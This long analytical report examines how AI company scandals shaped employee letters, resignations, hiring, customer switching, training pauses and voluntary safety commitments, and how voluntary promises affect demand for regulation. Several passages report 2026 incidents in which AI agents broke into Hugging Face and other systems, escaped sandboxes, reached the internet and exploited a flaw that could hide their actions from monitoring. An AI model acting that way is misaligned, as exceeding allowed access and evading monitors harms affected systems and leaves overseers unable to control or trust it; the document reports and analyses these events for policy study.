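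The AI ethics researcher Rumman Chowdhury also concluded, in *How to Build Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, that companies can't police themselves. An article in Lawfare cited the turmoil as evidence of the shortcomings of self-regulation. Such commentary shows how people used the crisis in the debate, but showing that it changed the writers' minds would require knowing what they thought in October 2023.

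The crisis could also reduce support for regulation. Bill Echikson, writing for the think tank CEPA, thought Europe and the United States might favour voluntary codes, at least for a while. France, Germany and Italy were already resisting binding rules for the most general AI models, and France's digital minister responded to Altman's dismissal by inviting him and his team to France. But Brando Benifei, one of the European Parliament's two negotiators on the AI Act, said the drama showed that "we cannot rely on voluntary agreements".

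Someone who thinks OpenAI's directors blundered by dismissing a popular chief executive without explaining why might want more experienced directors and no new law. Someone else might decide that safety-minded boards are the danger and that investors with billions at stake would be steadier. Schaake feared that reaction, worrying that the whole idea of giving investors less power might lose support because OpenAI had carried it out so badly. A third person might conclude that no company should be so important that a quarrel among six directors becomes a public problem, and therefore want more competition. The hosts of a Chicago Booth podcast asked which mechanism would govern AI best, and whether anyone should govern innovation at all.

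Many experts also doubt that governments would do better. Brandt and Segal, in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, report that only 5 percent of the foreign-policy experts in their 2026 survey expected domestic institutions, such as regulators and courts, to keep up with AI. One of the experts' main fears was regulatory capture, in which companies gain power over the officials who oversee them. More than 70 percent thought a serious AI accident was the most likely trigger for change. If they are right, a governance scandal without such an accident won't change much.

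Some insiders trust their employers' limits more than the government's intentions. In 2026, hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter about the Pentagon's demands on AI companies. According to Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in ‘solidarity’ with Anthropic*, they urged their companies to keep refusing to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or killing people without human oversight. People with these worries about the government may still want a safety regulator, but they have reason to care a great deal about who controls it.

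### Former directors and staff

Toner and McCauley argued for outside regulation in the Economist in May 2024, six months after losing their seats on OpenAI's board. They stood by the decision to dismiss Altman. The Star's *OpenAI responds to warnings of self governance by former board members* (2024) reports that they saw his return to the board and the departure of senior safety staff as bad signs for the company's experiment in self-governance. TIME (2024) quotes them as writing that, without external oversight, even well-meant self-regulation would "end up unenforceable".

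Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's new board, and Larry Summers rejected former board members' allegations against Sam Altman and pointed to the outside investigation they had ordered, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI board refutes allegations against CEO Sam Altman by former board members*. The new board did agree with the former members that AI needs "effective regulation". A company and its harshest critics can both endorse that phrase, so which rules each would accept matters more.

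In written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, Toner argued that nobody can yet reliably measure how dangerous an AI system is or say which safeguards would be enough (Toner, 2024). Companies also face enormous pressure to beat their competitors and raise money. Without an agreed safety standard that could delay a launch, they can end up doing only as much safety work as the launch date allows. On this argument, replacing Altman would not have solved the problem, because his successor would have faced the same pressure.

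She asked Congress for mandatory disclosure of safety tests and incidents, licensed outside auditors, legal protection for staff who raise concerns, and clearer rules on who is liable when AI causes harm. She also wanted the government to hire more technical experts, which partly addresses the worry that officials lack the skills for the job.

Toner told the senators that serving on the board had taught her "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". Her two and a half years as a director suggest she had once thought the role could make a difference. But she had worked on AI policy for eight years by then, and before the crisis she had co-written a research paper criticising some of OpenAI's safety practices. OODA Loop's *Former OpenAI board member calls for audits of top AI companies* reports that Altman tried to remove her from the board after she co-wrote it. The crisis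 probably lowered her opinion of internal governance more than it raised her support for regulation.

It also brought her a larger audience. TIME reports that more senior officials asked for her views in 2024 than in any previous year. A scandal can strengthen the case for regulation without changing anyone's mind, by making officials more interested in hearing from people who already supported it.

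William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher, described a clearer change of mind at the same hearing. In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) says he worked there for three years. TechTarget reports that he told the senators he had resigned because he "lost faith that by themselves they would make responsible decisions about AGI" (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI roughly as capable as a person). He thought the whole industry had an incentive to release products quickly, so he called for new policy instead of recommending a more careful company. However, his daily work may have influenced him more than the events that made the news, since employees see how a company makes decisions long before the public hears of a scandal.

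Saunders was one of 13 people, 11 of them current or former OpenAI staff, who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter dated 4 June 2024. The signatories wrote that AI companies have strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that specially designed corporate structures would not be enough to change this. They said that without effective government oversight, employees were among the few people who could hold the companies accountable, but confidentiality agreements kept them quiet. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, they wrote, because those laws mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the risks were not yet regulated.

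The signatories addressed all four of their demands to the companies, which should:

- stop banning criticism about risks, or punishing it by withholding money that staff have already earned;
- give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
- let staff raise such concerns in public, provided they protect trade secrets;
- not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

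The Decoder summarised the letter as a call for greater government oversight. That summary fits the signatories' reasoning better than it fits their demands, which a company could meet with voluntary commitments that it could later abandon.

The letter came out less than three weeks after the exit agreements became public, and its first demand would rule out such agreements. The scandal probably shaped what the signatories asked for, but their concerns predated it. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, had already resigned over safety. For other former employees, OpenAI's promise not to enforce the agreements removed a reason to stay silent. Public criticism could therefore have increased even if no more insiders held critical views.

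### Pacing the Frontier

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of rival AI companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that companies might soon automate AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people's ability to understand or control it. Because competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, they asked the US government to back international work on technical and institutional ways to control the pace of automated AI research at all the leading companies.

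The AI workers who signed the statement did not ask anyone to slow down yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of them, said they didn't want a pause. They wanted to be able to slow down later, with a third party's support. The statement didn't mention licences, audits or incident reports. It supports preparing for outside regulation but doesn't commit the signatories to any particular rule.

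*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) contains a copy of the list from that day, with 1,134 signatories, 867 of them named. The signatories include Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. The total reached 1,224 the next day, and Willison (2026) later put it at 1,324.

AI researcher Andrew Trask used employee numbers from LinkedIn to estimate what share of each company's staff had signed the open letter by the evening of 28 July. The blogger thezvi reproduces the estimates in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

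| Company | Signatures | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

These shares are rough. The staff totals include people in sales and recruitment, so the share among researchers could be higher. The Google share seems to be the number of signatures from across Google divided by the number of staff at DeepMind alone, which would make it too high.

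The timing suggests that the Hugging Face break-in led some people to sign, and Nolan writes that it appears to have caused widespread alarm inside the companies. Vie McCoy, a signatory at OpenAI, said recent events had shown that alignment needs more resources "than we thought", which is an explicit change of view, but about research priorities rather than regulation.

But Anthropic had called for tools to control the pace of AI in June, before the break-in. Its employees also signed at about three times the rate of OpenAI's, even though the scandal then involved only OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins two days after the statement came out. Its founders had left OpenAI to start the company, which has long presented itself as the more careful developer. Its high signing rate could easily reflect what its staff already believed, as well as the example of its chief executive,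 who signed.

Signing had also become much safer since 2024. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter did so anonymously, whereas about three-quarters of the 2026 signatories gave their names. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the new statement. The 2026 list may be much longer because more employees were worried, but also because they had less to fear from their managers and were agreeing to a milder request. At least two people, Neel Nanda and Daniel Ziegler, signed both letters.

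In thezvi's view, the statement's wording was kept mild to attract more signatures. Nate Soares of MIRI, a research group that warns that AI could cause human extinction, thought the signatories had played down the danger. He also doubted that oversight would do much good once AI systems could improve themselves.

After the break-in, the blogger's judgement of OpenAI changed more than the rules he wanted. He had already supported compulsory testing and transparency, and wanted any company that couldn't meet the requirements to pause. Afterwards he thought that OpenAI in particular might need to halt work and fix its models.

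### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had signed the July statement. On 8 September he announced his resignation on X, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence. Forlini (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views two days later. Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

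Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months, after working at OpenAI, and he left two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares. He told Mills that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising the company's value. He also criticised OpenAI, in which he still held a stake. Giving up the Anthropic shares makes it likely that he meant what he said, though he could still be wrong about the danger.

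The researcher who resigned from Anthropic did not expose a governance failure. He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors, but feared that the pressure to race would eventually make companies cut corners. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher’s resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026) reports that his main concern was AI that can improve itself. He cited the summer's break-ins as evidence of how dangerous AI had become, and they may have helped him decide to leave. But by his own account, the technology and the race to build it worried him more than a broken promise or a cover-up.

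Forlini complained that Coxon's warning left people anxious without saying what they should do about it. Huamani (2026) reports in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that Senator Bernie Sanders, who had already called for AI regulation, agreed with Coxon and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Two current Anthropic employees also agreed publicly.

Lichtenberg (2026) points out in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* that the warning was not new. More people paid attention to it this time. Social Europe suggested that the resignation might mark a turning point in the politics of AI regulation, though its survey predates the event.

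### The people who did not sign or resign

People who sign letters or resign in public are not a representative sample of AI company staff, because they chose to come forward. They probably differ from their colleagues in how worried they are, how much money they can afford to lose and how comfortable they are with media attention.

A list of signatures gives only a minimum level of support. If 9.8 percent of Anthropic's staff signed the July statement, the share who agreed with it could still have been 15 percent or 80 percent. Some of those who didn't sign may have opposed the request, while others may not have seen it in time or may never sign petitions. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff signed the 2023 letter demanding Altman's return, but many had a share sale at stake, so the signatures may overstate support for him.

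Resignations can also change the average opinion inside a company without changing anyone's mind. Suppose 30 of a company's 100 researchers want binding safety rules, and 10 of those 30 quit after a scandal. The share of researchers at the company who want such rules falls from 30 percent to 22 percent (20 of 90). A survey of current employees would then seem to show that the scandal had made researchers less keen on regulation. If the 10 who left all gave interviews, the news coverage would make it seem that researchers had become more keen on it.

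An anonymous survey could avoid this problem if the same employees answered the same questions before and after a scandal, including those who had left by then. No AI company is known to have published such a survey.

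## Where do people go after a scandal, and do priorities change?

Most of the best-known people who left OpenAI between 2020 and 2024 went on to build AI elsewhere, which supports half of the redistribution hypothesis. The other half, that priorities stay the same, is less well supported, because OpenAI and Anthropic both interrupted the training of their models in the summer and autumn of 2026.

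### Where OpenAI's leavers went

Any count of departures depends on who is included. The table below covers Anthropic's founders and people who led alignment, safety or policy work at OpenAI. It also includes Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned over safety, and Mira Murati, who briefly ran the company after Altman's dismissal. All of them left OpenAI in 2020–21 or in 2024 and then joined or founded an organisation. "Outside oversight" means an organisation that studies, tests or tries to influence AI companies without building a rival model.

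| Who | Work at OpenAI | Left | Next organisation | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's seven founders | Research, safety and policy | 2020–21 | Anthropic | Developer |
| Paul Christiano | Led alignment research | 2021 | Alignment Research Center | Outside oversight |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Governance research | April 2024 | AI Futures Project | Outside oversight |
| Ilya Sutskever | Chief scientist, co-led superalignment | May 2024 | Safe Superintelligence | Developer |
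| Jan Leike | Co-led superalignment | May 2024 | Anthropic | Developer |
| John Schulman | Co-founder, led alignment work after Leike | August 2024 | Anthropic, then Thinking Machines | Developer |
| Mira Murati | Chief technology officer | September 2024 | Thinking Machines | Developer |
| Miles Brundage | Led policy research | October 2024 | AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute | Outside oversight |
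| Lilian Weng | Led safety systems | November 2024 | Thinking Machines | Developer |

Twelve of these fifteen people went to another developer and three to outside oversight. Anthropic's seven founders left more or less together, so their moves are closer to one decision than seven. Of the people who left in 2024, five went to another developer and two to outside oversight. This count leaves out people who mainly spoke in public afterwards, such as William Saunders, and less senior staff whose moves attracted no attention, so a wider count could look different.

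Scandals did not cause all of these moves. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* lists Anthropic's founders, including Dario Amodei, who was once OpenAI's vice president of research, according to The Singju Post (2025). They left over OpenAI's direction almost three years before the board crisis, when the company had had no major governance scandal. Schulman said he did not leave over any neglect of alignment research at OpenAI. Leike fits the hypothesis best because he publicly criticised OpenAI's priorities and within two weeks had joined Anthropic to continue the same work.

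The board crisis itself moved hardly anyone, because the threatened exodus to Microsoft ended when the board gave way.

The count is also a poor measure of influence. Christiano's centre set up a team to test AI models, and that team became METR, the non-profit that later investigated the Hugging Face break-in. Christiano took a senior post at the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024. One person who leaves to work in outside oversight may do more to constrain the industry than several who join a competitor, or may have no significant effect.

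### What the hiring data show

The most widely quoted figures on staff movement come from SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm whose software tracks the careers of more than 650 million people. The firm has an interest in striking findings because its report also advertises that software. According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, 80 percent of the people Anthropic hired between 2021 and early 2023 were still there two years later. Google DeepMind kept 78 percent, OpenAI 67 percent and Meta 64 percent.

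The two-year periods run into early 2025, so some of them cover both the board crisis and the break-up of the superalignment team. But OpenAI's retention was slightly better than Meta's, and Meta had no comparable crisis in its AI work. SignalFire also gives no earlier figure for OpenAI, so the data can't show whether the company had always kept two-thirds of its hires or had kept more before its chief executive was dismissed.

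SignalFire also found that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. Fortune (2025) reported that the ratio for DeepMind was even higher, at almost 11 to 1. If scandals had been the main reason for joining Anthropic, OpenAI should have had the higher ratio. SignalFire's explanation was that Anthropic was the "hot new startup" and that DeepMind's large, long-serving team was likely to lose people.

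Company size can produce a lopsided ratio too. Suppose one company has 2,000 engineers, another has 500, and each loses 1 percent of its engineers to the other. Twenty people move one way and five the other, a ratio of four to one, even though engineers at both companies were equally likely to switch. The press accounts don't make clear whether SignalFire adjusted for company size.

Money was another reason to move. OODA Loop reports that in the summer of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg personally made offers to leading researchers at several rivals, and that Amodei declined to match the highest salaries. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big Tech, study shows* (2025) says that OpenAI and Anthropic were still so small and young that their retention was hard to assess.

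OpenAI kept growing after the scandals, from roughly 770 employees in November 2023 to more than 10,000 listed on LinkedIn by July 2026. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta were all adding engineers two to three times faster than they lost them. A company hiring at that rate can replace every researcher who resigns in protest and still grow, but the replacements may not share the worries of those who left.

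### Did customers switch?

Customers had their clearest chance to punish OpenAI after 27 February 2026, when it announced a deal to replace Anthropic on the Pentagon's classified systems. Anthropic had refused the Pentagon's terms for using its models. The contract was worth up to $200 million, and some users called for a boycott, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude overtakes ChatGPT in App Store as users boycott*. Users objected to what OpenAI had agreed to do rather than to a failure of its own checks, so this was not quite a governance scandal.

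The next day, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT 295 percent more often than on the Friday, according to *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026), published for the analytics firm Sensor Tower. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose 775 percent, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Anthropic's rival app, Claude, became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States.

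These percentages are large partly because they compare one day with the day before, and they don't measure how many people left. 9to5Mac noted that OpenAI had recently announced 900 million weekly users. If one in a thousand had left that weekend, Claude could have gained 900,000 users while ChatGPT kept 99.9 percent of its own. Deleting an app also doesn't close the account, and many people use both products.

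Claude was also rising before OpenAI signed the deal. It first entered the US top ten on 13 February, after a Super Bowl advertisement that mocked OpenAI's decision to put adverts in ChatGPT. By 22 February it had fallen to more than 20 places below the top, judging by the Appfigures data in Invezz's *ChatGPT uninstalls surge as OpenAI defence deal fuels app backlash* (2026), but Market Realist puts it sixth on Wednesday 25 February and fourth on Thursday. Most of the climb therefore came before Friday's announcement. Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon may have helped by putting its name in the news. Similarweb, another analytics firm, cautioned that politics might not be the only cause.

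It is unclear how long the switch lasted, because the download figures run only into the first days of March. Around that time, Anthropic said its free users had grown by more than 60 percent since January and its paying subscribers had more than doubled during 2026, but both counts start well before the boycott.

A longer-lasting shift should have appeared in the summer, when OpenAI's agents were breaking into other people's systems. Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 percent between the second and third quarters, to $16.8 billion, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz calls this a slowdown. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's share prospectus, he judges that Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI. He attributes this mostly to the quality of the models, because people disliked several of Anthropic's and OpenAI's new one was impressive. Anthropic had also disclosed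 break-ins by its own agents by then, so customers who wanted to avoid companies with runaway agents had no obvious alternative.

### Safety teams and their resources

Companies' spending and the work they stop are a better guide to whether priorities changed than their stated values. The best-documented promise of resources is still the computing power that OpenAI offered its superalignment team in 2023 and reportedly never delivered. By this measure, the board crisis did nothing for safety at OpenAI, or at least nothing that lasted beyond the team's closure in May 2024.

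The agent incidents had more visible effects. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that OpenAI moved resources towards safety in August 2026 after its agents escaped. This shift is hard to judge without knowing its size.

Anthropic said in November that it had already moved dozens of technical employees to work on alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, so 100 people are about 2 percent of the total, but they are a larger share of its technical staff, which is the fairer comparison. The first group came mainly from teams that train and run the models, so the company gave up work on its products to move them.

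In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive says the company has always devoted "a substantial fraction" of its efforts to AI's risks, but the size of that fraction before the move is missing. Moving 2 percent of staff is a big change if it was 10 percent, but a modest one if it was 40 percent.

Some of the transfers may also protect the business more than the public. Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems, and it was building restricted computing clusters to stop thieves from copying its model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A stolen model could be dangerous, but it would also be an enormous commercial loss, so even a company with no interest in safety would guard against theft.

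### Anthropic drops its pause pledge

Anthropic had the best-known commitment to pause AI development. From September 2023, its Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models by how dangerous they might become and listed the safeguards each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company would pause development and deployment if it could not put those safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. PC Gamer quotes the original text, which said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

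Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with a public safety roadmap, regular reports on the risks of the company's models, and outside review of those reports. Under an appendix on how Anthropic's actions will depend on its competitors, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over them.

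Semafor reports that one executive justified the change by saying unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic (2026) presented the revision as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. The reports and outside reviews may well give the public more information than before. But an outsider could in principle have caught Anthropic breaking the old rule, whereas the new policy leaves it to the company to weigh the risk against its competitive position. Anthropic had issued three further versions of the policy by the end of May.

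The new policy didn't seem to deter customers. Claude reached the top of the App Store four days after it took effect, largely because of Anthropic's reputation for having principles. Some of the people who installed Claude that weekend were probably avoiding a company they thought had given in to pressure, and few can have known that Anthropic had just withdrawn its own best-known promise. If customers reward a company's general reputation but overlook its specific commitments, their switching gives companies little reason to keep those commitments.

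Dropping a promise to pause doesn't prove that a company will never pause, and six months later Anthropic did.

### The training pauses of 2026

The pauses affected different stages of training. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns from enormous amounts of text and other data. In the later reinforcement learning stage, the model attempts tasks and the developer's software rewards it for succeeding. Models learn to act as agents during this later stage, and they can do damage if their sandbox fails to contain them.

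| Company | What it interrupted | How long | Prompted by | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks, announced 18 August | Hugging Face break-in | Started its largest planned run on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Riskier reinforcement learning, and outside cybersecurity tests | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | Claude models' unauthorised actions | Released a new model on 22 September |
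| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning and internal use of its most advanced models | 11 days, to 1 October | A research model reached the internet | Resumed in offline environments |
| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | A higher safety standard, according to Amodei | Still waiting in early December |

Anthropic paused some AI training in August, after OpenAI had done the same (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). The pause was awkward because Anthropic had previously said it would not need to pause if its safety guardrails were followed (Mills and Sabin, 2026, *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*).

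OpenAI's second pause led to the most concrete change. A research model had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, dated 23 October, describes how OpenAI rebuilt its training environments to work offline and then had its strongest models attack them. The attacking agents found previously unknown flaws. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as saying that the flaws let agents escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed them before resuming training.

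OpenAI published this account three weeks after it had resumed training. The day before, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, reported their findings from a pilot review earlier in the year. One flaw could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from OpenAI's monitoring. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

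The pauses are good evidence that the incidents changed what the companies did, but much weaker evidence that the scandal around them did. OpenAI says the September pause began around the 20th, several days before the company announced it, so nobody outside could yet have been angry about that escape. The earlier outcry over Hugging Face may have made managers quicker to act, and they may also have wanted to stop a system they couldn't contain, as engineers would after any serious accident.

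Anthropic's delay in November differs from the earlier cases because Amodei says no incident prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial", given that the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. Anthropic also stopped the general release of new advanced models and introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model for research on future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

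Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, questions how anyone outside Anthropic could know that the pause took place, since outsiders did not see the original schedule and will not see when training starts. The waiting rule also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides what qualifies. The author still believes that the schedule changed, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its prospectus on 26 October, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The best evidence that a voluntary pause is real therefore comes from securities law, which exists to protect investors.

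The prospectus gave a narrower reason for the delay than the essay did. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the prospectus described the delay as a way to prevent theft of the model weights and other intellectual property, and that it warned pauses could cost revenue and leave Anthropic behind its competitors. A month later, Amodei also gave improving alignment as a reason. Both reasons may be true, and investors and the public were always likely to hear different versions.

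### A careful rival, or one more competitor?

Amodei's case for leaving OpenAI is that a careful company can improve the others. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes how this works in recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He calls this the "Race to the Top". If he's right, people moving to a more careful company can change the priorities of the others.

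Some evidence supports him. Other developers adopted safety frameworks like the one Anthropic published in 2023, and GovAI notes that these frameworks became a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. His account of recruitment is harder to assess, because he has the most reason to believe it and a rival that copied a practice might have had other reasons.

Anthropic's withdrawal of its pause pledge is a problem for the argument. The pledge was the most demanding part of Anthropic's policy, and the company withdrew it because competitors weren't restraining themselves. On this point, rivals lowered Anthropic's standards more than Anthropic raised theirs.

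Amodei concedes the main objection, which is that the strategy works best for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". The people who left in 2020–21 now run Anthropic, which was worth $2 trillion at the peak of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026, and about $1.3 trillion by the end of that month. It has committed to roughly $800 billion of computing power. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that the company's core plan is to use AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Wharton professor David Hsu said in CBS News's *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* that the company was asking investors to "fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not keep up.

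The argument therefore depends on what would have happened without Anthropic. Amodei thinks the risk would be greater, because less careful companies would have built the same technology anyway. His critics can reply that a second well-funded leader made every company move faster. Nobody can rerun the past six years to find out. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts more than he argues when he writes that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

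The governance structure that former OpenAI employees set up at Anthropic, as an alternative to OpenAI's, also depends heavily on them. Anthropic's seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can choose most of the board. Investors can't easily force the founders to put profit first, but no one could easily stop the founders if they chose to do so.

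### What happens to the company they leave

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that people who are unhappy with an organisation can leave, which he called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit can push an organisation to improve, but the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave, and they would also have complained most effectively. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railway, which stayed inefficient even as it lost customers to lorries, because it could count on public money to cover the losses and the customers who might have fought for a better service had gone.

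Like the railway, OpenAI can easily absorb the loss. It has investors' money and far more applicants than it needs, so losing a dozen safety researchers does it little harm and removes their objections. Both leaders of its superalignment team had left by the end of May 2024, so neither could ask from inside the company what had happened to the computing power promised to the team.

Hirschman also saw that voice works better when the threat of exit is credible. OpenAI's staff showed this in November 2023, when their threat to leave brought Altman back. But in doing so they overturned a decision by the board, the body meant to restrain the company, so staff power can work against internal governance.

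OpenAI employees continued to voice concerns after others left. About 350 employees signed the July 2026 statement on pacing AI research, and in September the company postponed GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised concerns. It is unclear whether the researchers who resigned in 2024 could have secured a similar postponement at the time.

People who leave can still criticize the company, unless it has made that too expensive, as OpenAI's exit agreements did. How freely they can do so depends partly on where they go. Someone who joins a rival has a new employer's secrets to keep and owns shares in it, and their criticism of the old company sounds like marketing for the new one. Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project has no model to sell. Writing for the project in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) welcomed Anthropic's November measures as a step in the right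 direction, then argued that AI research should pause as soon as possible while governments try to negotiate an international slowdown. An Anthropic employee could say the same, but would be asking for a pause in the work that pays their salary.

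## Do companies' own promises reduce the demand for law?

A company's response to a scandal can weaken the demand for outside regulation. People who believe the company is fixing the problem have less reason to want a law about it, whether or not the fix works. After the agent incidents of 2026, AI companies paused some training and made new voluntary commitments. No study has measured how those commitments affected public opinion, so the best evidence comes from experiments on environmental policy.

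### Experiments on environmental promises

In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested how three groups that press for environmental rules (voters, activists and government officials) responded to voluntary programmes in which companies limit the harm they do. In these experiments, fairly modest programmes made all three groups less keen on tougher regulation. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

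An industry can therefore protect itself from strict rules by getting every company to sign an undemanding promise. Malhotra explained in an article for his business school, Stanford GSB (2019), that companies try to signal to citizens, activists and politicians that they are solving the problem themselves, so that such rules seem unnecessary. Full participation probably helps because it leaves no obvious offender for a law to target. The result for officials also matters, since a promise could stall a bill without changing voters' minds.

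But a company's action might draw attention to a problem, or show that solving it is affordable. Dana and Nadler, in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, tested both possibilities in two studies of politically contested practices, such as cage-free eggs and sustainable forestry. They found that public support for making a practice compulsory could rise when companies announced a change, though the effect depended on people's politics.

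These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring what companies had already begun to do, while Malhotra and colleagues asked about rules stricter than the voluntary programme. A voluntary step could make people more willing to require that step by law but less willing to go further.

### What happens when the promise looks false

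Kolcava (2022), in *Greenwashing and public demand for government regulation*, tested what happens when someone accuses companies of greenwashing, or making their business look greener than it is. He summarised the expected effect in a formula from his earlier work:

R = R(P(L), M(L))

People want more government policy when they expect it to be effective, and less when they think further action by companies would be expensive. When companies already seem to be doing a lot, people expect new policy to achieve less, because less remains for the government to fix. They also expect further action to cost more, because companies have already made the cheap improvements. Both beliefs reduce the demand for regulation. An accusation of greenwashing should make companies seem to be doing less, and so increase that demand.

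In late 2019, Kolcava surveyed 2,112 Swiss adults about either throwaway plastic in shops or carbon emissions from imported cars. He randomly assigned each person one of three texts. The first, a placebo, described a parliamentary procedure. The second described companies' voluntary measures, such as retailers' promise to cut plastic packaging by at least 12,000 tonnes. The third contained the same promises, followed by what looked like a magazine article dismissing them as greenwashing.

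The accusation made people more cynical about the companies' measures, which they rated 0.68 points less effective on a seven-point scale than the placebo group did, or about 41 percent of a standard deviation. But it did not significantly increase support for compulsory company reports or for a law that would drastically reduce the use of the products. Support for compulsory reports was 0.16 points higher than among people who had read only the promises, a difference that could easily be chance.

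Relative to the length of each scale, the 0.16-point rise is similar in size to the effects in the bank scandal experiments. It is about 2.7 percent of the distance from the bottom to the top of a seven-point scale, while the bank scandals moved readers by 2.5 to 3.3 percent of a five-point scale. The bank researchers could distinguish such a small effect from zero because more than 13,000 people read either a scandal article or the neutral one, whereas Kolcava had about 700 people in each group.

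The order in which people learn things may matter more. Among left-leaning and environmentally minded respondents, reading about the promises reduced support for government intervention, and the later accusation did not raise it above the level in the placebo group. An industry that breaks a promise may therefore face no more demand for regulation than if it had never made one. Kolcava's respondents read the accusation within minutes of the promise, but in practice an industry might face less pressure for years before anyone exposed a broken promise. Egorov and Harstad, in *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, reach a related conclusion with a mathematical model in which self-regulation saves administrative costs but causes delays.

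Among right-leaning respondents, by contrast, the promises did not reduce support for regulation, and the accusation raised it above the placebo level on some measures. Kolcava didn't randomly assign political views, so these comparisons are only suggestive. They do fit the ceiling effect, because the people whose support rose were the ones who had wanted less regulation to begin with.

### What the AI companies promised

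On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay saying that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. His reasons were that AI had become much better at helping to build its successors and that the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a large group of misbehaving agents could do. He worried that a similar group could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months, though he presented this as a fear rather than a calculated forecast.

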